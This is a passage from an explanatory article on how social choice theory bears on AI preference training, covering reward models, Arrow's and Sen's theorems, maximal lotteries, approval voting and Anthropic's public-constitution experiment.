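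In experiments on artificial data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as embeddings became richer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation may not be the best. Cycles alone cannot explain that conclusion. If a richer embedding preserves every distinction that a coarser one makes, a reward model can use it to give exactly the same scores, so its best possible fit cannot be worse. Any deterioration must come from restrictions on the scores or from imperfect fitting. A positive agreement cost also does not prove that there is a Condorcet cycle. If 70% of people prefer Autonomy to Benefit, 70% prefer Benefit to Candour, and 70% prefer Autonomy to Candour, the majorities form a ranking, but Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two figures would predict 84% for the third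 rather than 70%.

### When training respects majorities and unanimity

In the 55/45 case, the majority relation is a consistent ranking, with Autonomy first, Benefit second and Candour third. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires a method to reproduce such a ranking whenever one exists. A standard reward model fails this test even with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores it can assign.

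A simple change to the data restores it in this case. Halpern and Micha note that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these verdicts follows Copeland's rule, ranking responses by the number of rivals they beat. Autonomy then comes first with two victories. In the three-group example each option has one victory, so they still tie. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

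Work from 2025 gives another condition under which standard training respects majorities. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency, and selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, when a single person labels each comparison. The "majority" on each pair is then one person's answer, so the result protects the majority in the recorded labels, which may differ from the majority of the public. Suppose that three people drawn at random from the 55/45 public each label a different one of the three pairs. Autonomy wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, Benefit wins both of its own 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time.

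So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models calculate scores from embeddings, which can make them violate even unanimity. Ge and colleagues showed this in 2024 for *linear* rewards, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a summary by one of Ge's co-authors, reports that Bradley–Terry fitting with linear rewards fails both pairwise majority consistency and *Pareto optimality*, another name for unanimity. Even if every labeller prefers one response to another, the reward model may give the second a higher score. This can happen even when each labeller's own preferences are linear.

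*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this with an example that has only one labeller. Three responses are represented by the pairs (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the labeller's true weights are 0.1 and 1. Her scores are therefore 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so she ranks the third response above the second. A linear reward is then fitted to her preferences, with the constraint that its squared weights sum to 1. Because the first response differs greatly from the other two, which are almost identical, the loss depends mainly on keeping the first well ahead. The weights that minimise the loss are therefore close to 1 and 0. They give the third response a score of about −0.01, below the second's score of 0, which reverses the labeller's preference between the two.

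Even without a limit on the weights, disagreement among several labellers has a similar effect. When people disagree about a pair of responses, a large gap between the two scores incurs a heavy loss on the labels that favour the lower-scored response. This keeps the scores within a sort of budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve very different responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy then find that the problem remains if the weighted sum is replaced with a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of fixed width with bounded parameters. For polynomials, their proof needs only three voters, but the number of responses grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. More flexible rewards therefore seem to make these counterexamples larger without ruling them out.

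Better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Under some further assumptions, it is enough that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in every direction. Majority consistency can still fail. Ge and colleagues instead devised a new fitting rule, a variant of Copeland's rule that meets both requirements with linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to improve the data and keep the usual fitting procedure, because that is easier to combine with existing training methods. They also observe that unanimity matters most when a few written principles replace the voters, because a large group of people will rarely all agree about a pair of responses.

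### Does Arrow's theorem rule out democratic training?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues from social choice theory that no democratic version of RLHF can align one AI system with everybody. The argument assumes that the labellers represent the users perfectly, so hiring a more diverse group would not help. Mishra first infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no uniquely correct rule for combining labellers' rankings. Two companies could therefore hire labellers with identical preferences and still produce differently aligned models by combining the labels differently.

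Mishra illustrates this with three responses, which 30% of labellers rank 1-2-3, 45% rank 2-3-1, and 25% rank 3-1-2. Response 2 has the most first places, but response 1 wins under instant runoff once response 3 drops out. The head-to-head majorities also form a cycle, so simple majority rule selects no winner, although Mishra expects it to.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from Arrow's theorem that one must weaken independence. This works as a reply to Mishra, whom they mention only in a footnote. Standard RLHF already weakens independence, because it follows the Borda count, and it has no dictator. Arrow's theorem therefore shows that every version of democratic training will have some defect, not that such training is impossible. The 55/45 case shows the Borda count's defect.

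The two papers are closer in their practical recommendations. Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rule in the *model card*, the document that describes a model's training and limits. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately. In one of their designs, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from that. In another, the developer models how different kinds of people would rate each response, simulates a representative population, and combines the simulated ratings by a stated formula. Neither design avoids Arrow's theorem, but outsiders could see which rule the developer used and object to it.

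A voting rule in RLHF also has to work from a sample of people and questions, which Arrow's original framework does not cover. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves a version of the theorem for this setting. The mechanism sees randomly drawn people's rankings on randomly drawn issues and must produce a collective ranking on every issue. With three or more possible outcomes per issue, and no restriction on which rankings it can produce, no such mechanism can have all three of the following properties with near certainty as the sample grows:

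- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It satisfies independence.
- It settles on one order for any two outcomes unless the public splits exactly evenly between them.

There is no separate condition against dictators, because a mechanism that receives only anonymous samples cannot favour any individual. Bradley–Terry fitting fails independence, as the 55/45 case shows. It can also fail the third condition. In the three-group example, the public splits two to one on every pair, but the scores tie, so chance determines the order, however large the sample.

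Qiu also considers systems that cannot produce every combination of rankings, since a trained model's answers to different questions are often linked. In Qiu's example, a jury recommends sentences for two burglars, one who stole 5,000 dollars and one who stole 50,000, and must not treat the lesser thief more harshly. Moving community service above prison for the lesser thief never breaks this rule, but the opposite move might. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes *privileged* when the system can always switch to it, whatever else it has decided. Each privileged order can be drawn as an arrow from the higher outcome to the lower one. If the arrows for any issue form a circle of three or more outcomes, the impossibility holds for suitably adapted versions of the three conditions.

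Such a circle describes the freedom of the system, unlike a Condorcet cycle, which describes the opinions of the public. It exists whenever a question is unconnected to the others and allows every ranking. Qiu proves only a weaker form of the converse. For any pattern of arrows without such a circle, some system with at least those arrows can satisfy the conditions, but Qiu does not show that every system with that pattern can. Links between a model's answers might therefore make it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but nobody has shown that the links in real language models do.

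Another response to Arrow's theorem is to require less than a full ranking. Reddy, in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, contrasts Mishra's argument with a 2024 handbook chapter by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, *Aligned with Whom?* Korinek and Balwit accept the theorem but deny that it forces us to give up on aligning AI with society. An AI can follow a partial ordering made up of broadly shared values, such as avoiding loss of life and harmful discrimination. Where society really disagrees, they suggest that the AI should fall back on respect for fundamental rights.

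If "broadly share" means unanimous agreement, the partial ordering in the 55/45 case ranks Benefit above Candour but does not place Autonomy. In the three-group example, people do not all agree about any pair, so the ordering is empty. The proposal avoids cycles but does not give a complete ranking, and it is probably enough to rule out the worst behaviour. On questions where users really differ, the assistant's behaviour would depend mostly on the list of rights.

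### Rights and the liberal paradox

The second half of Mishra's argument is that rights cause a contradiction of their own. It relies on Sen's 1970 theorem, known as the *liberal paradox*. Suppose at least two people each have the right to decide between two options that concern only themselves. Sen proved that no method of social choice can respect both these rights and unanimity for every possible set of preferences.

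Stanford gives the classic example. Either Prude reads a controversial book, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by unanimity "Prude" beats "Lewd", which completes a cycle in which each option loses to another.

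Mishra's version concerns three statements a model might make about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, or that the matter is complicated. One labeller prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". These preferences do not produce Sen's paradox. If the first labeller decides between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "complicated" and "not fascist", the model should say "not fascist". This is consistent with the only preference they share, which is for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's theorem is still correct, but a conflict would require the second labeller to rank "fascist" first and "complicated" last, which makes little sense for someone who objects to the accusation.

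The larger difficulty for Mishra is that a language model does not have to give everybody the same response. One of his examples is a student who does not want to see language she considers racist. An assistant can avoid such language in her conversations without changing anyone else's. A conflict of Sen's kind arises only when people also care about what others receive, which Stanford calls *nosy* preferences. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves.

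Nosy preferences about AI are common, and some are reasonable. One of Stanford's examples is not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. These instructions endanger third parties, so a developer can deny that access to them is a private matter. When a choice is private, the developer can let each user decide and ignore what others would prefer for her. In cases like that of the book, this means overriding a preference that everybody shares. Many people would accept that, but a developer who claims to follow the public's wishes should admit to overriding them in such cases.

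Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This does not follow, because the theorem shows only that rights and unanimity conflict for some sets of preferences. He recommends building separate models for particular tasks or groups instead of one for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues compare this option to friends splitting up when they cannot agree on a restaurant. They warn that it may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that AIs with different goals may come into conflict. Separate models also only reduce the disagreement among each model's users, and Arrow's theorem applies even to two people with three options.

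## Lotteries over responses: Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can express only a ranking and turns the cycle in the three-group example into a tie. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced a method that replaces the score with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers the first. The method then trains the language model towards a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average when people compare a response drawn from each.

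### A game with two players

Imagine a game in which two players each submit one response. If 60% of people prefer the first player's response, she wins 20 points, the majority margin, and her opponent loses 20. A player may also submit a lottery, and then her average margin counts. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only her own choice. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that this game has an equilibrium in lotteries. Both players have the same options and payoffs, so neither has an advantage, and an equilibrium lottery must at least break even against anything the opponent submits. If M(*y*, *z*) is the margin by which people prefer *y* to *z*, the lottery *p* must satisfy

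p(y₁)M(y₁, z) + p(y₂)M(y₂, z) + … ≥ 0 for every response *z*.

Checking single responses is enough, because the result against a lottery is an average of the results against the responses in it.

In social choice theory, Germain Kreweras described this solution in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in depth in 1984 under the name *maximal lottery*. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes it as a randomised analogue of a Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that Nash learning optimises for the same lottery. Nash learning maximises a policy's probability of winning a comparison against the opponent most likely to beat it, and the margin is twice that probability minus one, so this also maximises the margin. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent choose at random.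 Labellers may tend to pick whichever response they see first, so developers have to shuffle the order.

Suppose Autonomy beats Benefit by 10 points, Benefit beats Candour by 20, and Candour beats Autonomy by 30. The maximal lottery gives Autonomy a probability of 1/3, Benefit 1/2 and Candour 1/6. Against each possible opponent, it earns these points:

| Opponent | From Autonomy (1/3) | From Benefit (1/2) | From Candour (1/6) | Total |
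|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Benefit | +3.3 | 0 | −3.3 | 0 |
| Candour | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Benefit gets the most because the widest margin, 30 points, separates Candour from Autonomy. In the three-group example the margins are all equal, so each option gets 1/3. (Some theorists use only the direction of each majority and ignore its size, which gives 1/3 each in both cases.)

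Given the first set of margins, a reward model would rank Autonomy last, because it has the lowest Borda count, below Benefit and Candour, which tie. The lottery instead gives Autonomy twice the probability of Candour, because Autonomy beats Benefit, the most likely opponent.

### When the solution has to mix

Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no exact ties, the solution mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats, on average, any lottery that sometimes gives another response, so when one exists the solution always gives it. Conversely, if the solution always gives the same response, no other response beats it, so it is the Condorcet winner. A mixed solution contains at least three responses, because a mixture of two loses to whichever of them beats the other.

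A cycle therefore doesn't always produce a mixture. In the earlier example, where a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle, the language model would always give the fourth. More generally, the lottery includes only members of the *winning set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside it, and may exclude some of those too. Liu and colleagues give a case in which four responses form a single cycle, but the lottery gives three of them one-third each and the fourth nothing. The fourth beats one of the other three and loses to two, all by equal margins, so it loses to them on average.

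In the 55/45 case from the previous section, Nash learning always selects Autonomy, the Condorcet winner, whereas the reward model selected Benefit. This corrects the reward model's failure to follow the majority, but it always gives the other 45% the response they rank last. When a question has only two possible answers, Nash learning always selects the majority's choice, even if the majority is 51%.

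Liu and colleagues are more hopeful that the trained model can preserve minority preferences. A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as responses are added, so the model will almost certainly randomize among several responses. But like the cycles in their Luce model, this variety comes from asking few people about many responses, and it need not reflect the preferences of any minority in the public. If one response has the largest weight, a large enough panel would identify it as the winner, and the trained model would then always give it.

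### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked whether training reaches the lottery that the mathematics predicts. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model not yet trained to follow instructions, for its favourite colour. For each simulated public, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each recording which of two randomly drawn colours a randomly drawn person preferred. They then trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method in the same family as Nash learning.

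| Simulated public | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 5 rank blue, red, green; 2 in 5 rank red, green, blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Equal thirds in a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

A clear majority of the first public prefers blue, but red has the higher Borda count, 7 points to 6. In the cycle, RLHF apparently turned a small accidental lead for green into a fixed answer.

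The experiment used simulated voters and single-word answers, so it shows that the training method can find a maximal lottery in a very simple setting. It provides no evidence about how often real labellers' preferences require one.

### Independence and Arrow's theorem

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the second test that maximal lotteries satisfy independence. The test was easy because everybody in it ranks green below red, so adding green could not create a cycle. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a harder case, which fits the three-group example exactly. If Autonomy and Benefit are the only options, Autonomy wins by two to one and the lottery always selects it. Adding Candour completes the cycle and raises Benefit's probability from 0 to 1/3, although nobody has changed how they rank Autonomy against Benefit.

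One advantage of the lottery over the Borda count is that near-duplicates do not distort the result. If the list contained ten rewordings of Benefit, they would share Benefit's probability, and the other two options would keep theirs.

Maximal lotteries do satisfy independence in one sense. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt consider collective preferences over lotteries as well as over single options. They require unanimity, equal treatment of all voters, and a version of independence. This version says that the collective comparison of lotteries over a set of options must depend only on how people compare lotteries over that set. Exactly one rule meets these requirements, and the best lotteries under it are the maximal ones. Adding Candour to the list doesn't change the collective preference for Autonomy over Benefit. Autonomy stops being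 the best choice only because Candour beats it.

This result does not satisfy all of Arrow's collective ordering condition. The collective preference still contains the original cycle, so it is not transitive, but there is always some lottery that no other lottery beats. The theorem also restricts people's attitudes to risk. Each person must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better result, regardless of how much better it is. Suppose group 1 values Autonomy at 10, Benefit at 9 and Candour at 0, as in the earlier addition example, and must choose between Benefit for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of Autonomy and a 40% chance of Candour. Under the theorem's assumption, the group prefers the gamble because it gives a better result than Benefit 60% of the time, even though the gamble has an expected utility of 6 and Benefit has a utility of 9.

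With the same utilities, group 1 has a reason to lie. If it claims to rank Benefit first and Autonomy second, Benefit beats both other options and the lottery always picks it. The group then gets a utility of 9, compared with an average of 6.3 when it reports honestly. Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random, doesn't create this incentive.

### Training that goes round in circles

For a short list of options, a computer can find the maximal lottery quickly by linear programming. A language model has too many responses for that, so developers approach the solution in rounds. The model generates responses, people or a preference model compare them, and training makes the winners more common. If the preferences form a cycle, this process may never settle. When Autonomy is common, Candour wins most of its comparisons and spreads. Benefit then starts to beat Candour and spreads in turn,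 after which Autonomy starts to beat Benefit.

Chen, He and colleagues proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (February 2026) that this can happen with identity preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. Each round starts from a reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × win rate), where β sets the strength of the update. A second setting, λ, is the share of comparison responses that come from the current model instead of a fixed source. A third, α, sets how closely the reference model follows the current model, from 0, where the reference never changes, to 1, where it is always the current model.

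Suppose each of three options beats the next with probability 1/2 + *a*, and the fixed source and the original reference model give all three equal probability. One-third each is then a resting point. But if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1,

a model that starts close to this point, but not exactly on it, will keep oscillating around it. In the three-group example *a* is 1/6. With α at 0.9, the oscillation begins once β times λ exceeds about 4.5. With α at 1, it happens however weak the updates are, as long as some comparison responses come from the current model. The assistant's leading priority would then depend on the round in which the developer stopped training, much as the result of a two-round vote depends on who sets the agenda.

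Chen and colleagues also prove that the model converges from any starting point if the updates are weak enough and the reference model stays close enough to the original. Munos and colleagues' method relies on a similar anchor, because the model in training competes against a mixture of itself and the initial model. They prove that the last model in the series reaches the equilibrium of a modified game that penalises departures from the initial model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty also guarantees a single equilibrium. However, the penalty shifts the result away from the exact maximal lottery and towards the model's behaviour before anyone consulted the public.

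To test their theory on human data, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. They built tables of win rates for sets of four responses. Of these tables, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 had a strongly consistent ranking. They ran the update formula on each table for 3,000 rounds. Oscillation grew stronger in the cyclic tables as α or β times λ increased. With consistent rankings, the same increases made the model give the top response almost every time.

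The 118 cyclic tables do not measure how often labellers' majorities cycle, because Chen and colleagues compared each pair of responses on only one of the rated qualities, picked at random each time. Many of the cycles may therefore come from switching the standard between pairs, as an inconsistent individual might. The researchers also tested only the formula, without training a language model.

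### Modelling the ranking and the cycle separately

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. Running a model on every pair of responses is slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. An earlier design, the *general preference model*, avoids this by giving each response a position in space and calculating each head-to-head result from the two responses' positions. In two dimensions, one can picture the responses on a circle, where each beats whatever lies in the half-circle clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced responses then form a cycle, but no fourth response can beat all three, because no half-circle contains them all. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang and colleagues proved in May 2026 that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member.

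Their own model adds an ordinary reward. The log-odds that people prefer *y* to *z* are

r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where *r* is a reward score and *c* is a cyclic part that changes sign when *y* and *z* swap places. Zwicker's division of majority margins into a Borda part and a cyclic part follows the same idea. Because *c* cannot exceed a fixed size, a response with a high enough reward beats everything else, however complicated the cycle below it.

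Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, then towards 100% for those that also learned the cycle. The combined model learned to recognise the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional general preference model and ended up more accurate. A two-dimensional general preference model failed to learn the cycle.

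They also propose a training schedule that starts with the ranking. In the first round the reward part has double weight and the cyclic part none, and over later rounds the two weights move towards equality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which one language model judges another's answers, the resulting model won 44.75% of comparisons, 1.75 percentage points more than with fixed weights. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, it won 46.8%, against 40.9% for a model trained with a single reward score. These tests measure the general quality of answers, not whether the model represents a divided public any better. The convergence proof for the schedule covers only the average of all the models produced during training, but a developer normally releases the last one.

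The size of the cyclic part is an unreliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are. The division between the cyclic part and the ranking is clean only if the positions average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may therefore include some of the ranking.

### One assistant with several sets of values

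A lottery over the wording of replies is usually harmless. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of summarising the French Revolution. No single summary is likely to beat all others, but there may be a winning set of good ones, and any of them would do. Users expect a language model to phrase things differently each time.

Lotteries are less suitable for choosing between values. When the patient asks for help with a letter to stop her treatment, the lottery for the three-group example has the assistant write the letter, argue against her decision, or set out the likely consequences, each a third of the time. If she doesn't like the response, she can ask again, and after three attempts she has a 70% chance of having received the letter at least once. A lottery is therefore nearly useless for refusals meant to protect other people, since a persistent user will eventually get past it.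 It also works poorly for long tasks, because an assistant that drew a new priority at each of twenty steps would almost certainly undo some of its own work.

A developer can reduce the inconsistency by drawing less often. With one draw per user, each patient gets consistent treatment, but two patients with the same request may get different treatment purely by luck. A single draw for everyone makes the assistant predictable, but it also decides the whole public's priorities at random, so it is open to the objection that random dictatorship leaves momentous decisions to chance.

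Defenders of the lottery argue that it is fair. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig quote an earlier judgment that "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery" as this method prescribes it, with the caveat that public opinion must first be consulted and perhaps educated. The argument is convincing for a perfectly symmetric cycle, because any fixed choice would favour one group over two others with equally good claims. Halpern and Micha add that the mixture reflects a disagreement that a single answer would hide.

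Fairness to minorities in general is a weaker argument for the maximal lottery, because it protects them only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the 55/45 case, random dictatorship would choose the smaller group's preferred response 45% of the time, while the maximal lottery would never choose it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model that has only been pretrained already resembles a random dictatorship in which each person's weight depends on how much they wrote. If so, Nash learning could remove a minority's views from a model that previously expressed them some of the time.

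The lottery is also fragile when votes are close. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the method to choose among AI models, shows that small changes in the margins can shift the probabilities even when no majority reverses. If a majority does reverse, the probabilities can jump. In the 2021 Minneapolis council election, a maximal lottery over the three candidates in the cycle would have given Robin Wonsley Worlobah a 72% chance, Yusra Arab 23% and Cam Gordon 5%. If eight voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab's chance would have been 100%.

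### A short menu instead of a draw

When no single option satisfies a majority, a developer can offer several and let each user choose. A set of options is a *Condorcet winning set* if, for each option outside it, fewer than half of the voters prefer that option to every member of the set. In the three-group example, any two priorities form such a set. If the assistant offers Autonomy and Benefit, only group 3 prefers Candour to both.

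*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) shows how badly a single choice can fail. Six voters rank six options in the same circular order, but each voter starts one place further round. Whichever option wins, five of the six voters prefer the same alternative to it. But if the first and fourth options are both available, at most two voters prefer any one other option to both.

A menu of two options is not always enough, but Song and colleagues proved in 2026 that a menu of five always is, for any number of voters and options. Zilberstein and colleagues used a computer search to show that a menu of three suffices when there are fewer than nine options in total. Nobody yet knows whether three or four suffice in general. The standard is fairly modest, since just under half the voters may still prefer the same missing option to everything on the menu.

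A menu avoids the lottery's arbitrariness and the need to rank the options. It works well when users differ in taste and their choices affect only themselves. A menu cannot settle what the assistant should do when the choice affects somebody else, because the user would be choosing for that person too. Even in private matters, a menu is not neutral between the values on it. Letting the patient choose between a letter and an attempt to change her mind already puts her own decision first, which is what Autonomy means, and two-thirds of the public in the example would rather the assistant put Candour first.

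## Voting on principles: approval ballots and public constitutions

Cycles arise because voters compare options with one another and a different majority can win each comparison. In a 2019 talk, *Rational group decision-making*, Mahendra Prasad, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed keeping majority rule but dropping the comparisons. Voters would mark the options they can accept, and the option accepted by the most voters would win. Approval ballots suit written constitutions for AI systems because people can accept or reject each principle without ranking a long list. The AI company Anthropic used similar ballots in 2023, when about a thousand Americans wrote a constitution for a language model.

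### Consent instead of preference

Prasad compares each option to a contract that a voter can sign or refuse. On an *approval ballot*, the voter marks every option she would sign, and the option with the most marks wins. In his example, three friends order a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would eat either, and the third accepts only cheese. Cheese wins because all three consent to it, even though a majority prefers pepperoni.

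Approvals and first choices can give opposite results. Prasad cites polls of Republican voters before the 2016 US presidential nomination, which asked people whom they liked best and whom they would be willing to support. From July 2015 Donald Trump led on first choices, usually with 20% to 30%, but he never led on willingness to support. On that measure, he came fourth out of four and joint last out of three in the last two polls before he secured the nomination. A developer who asked each person for one favourite principle might adopt one with a small but enthusiastic following.

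In a separate chapter on AI, Prasad combines approval voting with a four-stage sequence he takes from Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's version, people first choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. They then write a constitution, pass laws under it and apply the laws to particular cases, learning more about their circumstances at each stage. A developer might similarly ask the public to settle broad principles first, then rules for areas such as medical advice, and finally how to respond in particular conversations. Each stage would limit the next, so a vote about one patient's letter could not overturn a principle the public had already adopted.

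Prasad adds that the best way to decide depends on the voters. If all the three-year-olds in a class copy one bully, a majority vote on when to cross the road reflects only the bully's opinion, and the class should obey the teacher. Condorcet wanted people to vote by post because he feared that meetings would produce parties, whose members would stop thinking for themselves.

### Where voters draw the line

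Approval totals, like any numerical scores, can't form a cycle. In the three-group example, the totals depend on how many options each group accepts:

| | Autonomy | Benefit | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group approves only its favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1 also approves Benefit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 also approves Candour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 3 also approves Autonomy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every group approves its top two | 2 | 2 | 2 |

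The rankings are the same in every row, but any of the three priorities can win. If one group compromises, its second choice wins, so each group has a reason to wait and hope that another compromises instead.

Prasad claims that approval voting satisfies both transitivity and independence. He is right if voters divide the options into two classes and have no preferences within either class. Voters then prefer Autonomy to Benefit exactly when they approve Autonomy but not Benefit. The majority margin between any two options therefore equals the difference between their approval totals, so majorities cannot cycle. But group 1 ranks the three options at three levels, so the assumption excludes it. In Arrow's terms, Prasad gives up unrestricted domain, as he acknowledges when he calls approval voting the system with the "least restricted domain" that meets his conditions.

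When voters have finer preferences, independence holds only if they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in the same place whatever else is on the list. Suppose the list contains only Autonomy and Benefit, and each group approves the one it prefers. Autonomy wins by two groups to one. When the developer adds Candour, group 1, which ranks it last, approves Benefit as well as Autonomy to keep Candour out, and group 3 approves only Candour. Benefit now wins with two approvals against one for each of the others, although no group has changed how it ranks Autonomy and Benefit. Wording the ballot as "Could you accept an assistant that follows this principle?" may encourage people to apply a fixed standard, but the developer cannot tell from the ballots whether they did.

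One commenter on an online forum made a related objection to Prasad's paper on majority rule, calling it sleight of hand to treat approval ballots as complete expressions of voters' preferences, as Prasad must to make approval voting fit Arrow's conditions. If a good method fits the conditions only under that assumption, the commenter argued, theorists should find new conditions. Prasad replied that his paper was a *reductio ad absurdum* in which he granted more or less everything that Riker and Arrow assumed about voting systems and still arrived at approval voting as a form of majority rule. That is a fair answer to Riker, but it gives no reason to think real voters see options in only two classes. Prasad also accepts that majority rule has other reasonable interpretations, including the Borda count.

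### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic ran the 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the result was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but accepted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because pilot participants had often submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

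Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements and generally required each person to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not implement, such as keeping the AI up to date with the news, 275 statements remained.

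The organisers used Polis's standard method to sort participants by their voting patterns, which produced two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other, rather than simply counting approvals. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If everybody in one group agrees but only 70% of the other does, the score is 0.70, however small the other group is. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one on every statement.

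The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to choose one response over another, which gave 75 principles.

Like approval totals, these scores cannot cycle, but they violate a form of independence. The opinion groups depend on votes about the whole list, so a new statement that divides people differently could change the groups and therefore an older statement's score. A popular new statement could also push the lowest-scoring idea out of the top 95.

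Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the announcement of the project in October 2023, explains how the principles enter training. For each prompt, a grader model decides which of two responses is more consistent with a principle, and these verdicts help to train the reward model. The researchers trained one model with the public's principles and another in the same way with Anthropic's, then compared them:

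| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess and come from people who compared the models in conversation. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The announcement reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper reported a barely significant one. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to opinion surveys were slightly less like those of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

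Lower bias was the only clear improvement, and Anthropic describes it as small. The evaluations did not measure whether either model followed its constitution. Anthropic thought using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts.

### What the public left undecided

Participants agreed with each other about most statements. The median gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation might transcend partisan divides. But voting on principles one at a time makes agreement easier, because few people object to honesty, kindness or freedom when they don't have to give anything up for it.

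Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes all three priorities from the three-group example. One principle favours the response that "most respects human autonomy", another favours the one least likely to harm the user, and a third favours the one that is "as truthful as possible". None of the 75 principles settles which comes first when the patient asks for help with her letter.

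Some participants did propose priorities. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers left out both because neither had support across the two opinion groups. Their rule favoured shared values and excluded statements that ranked them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and say that such choices need much more human input.

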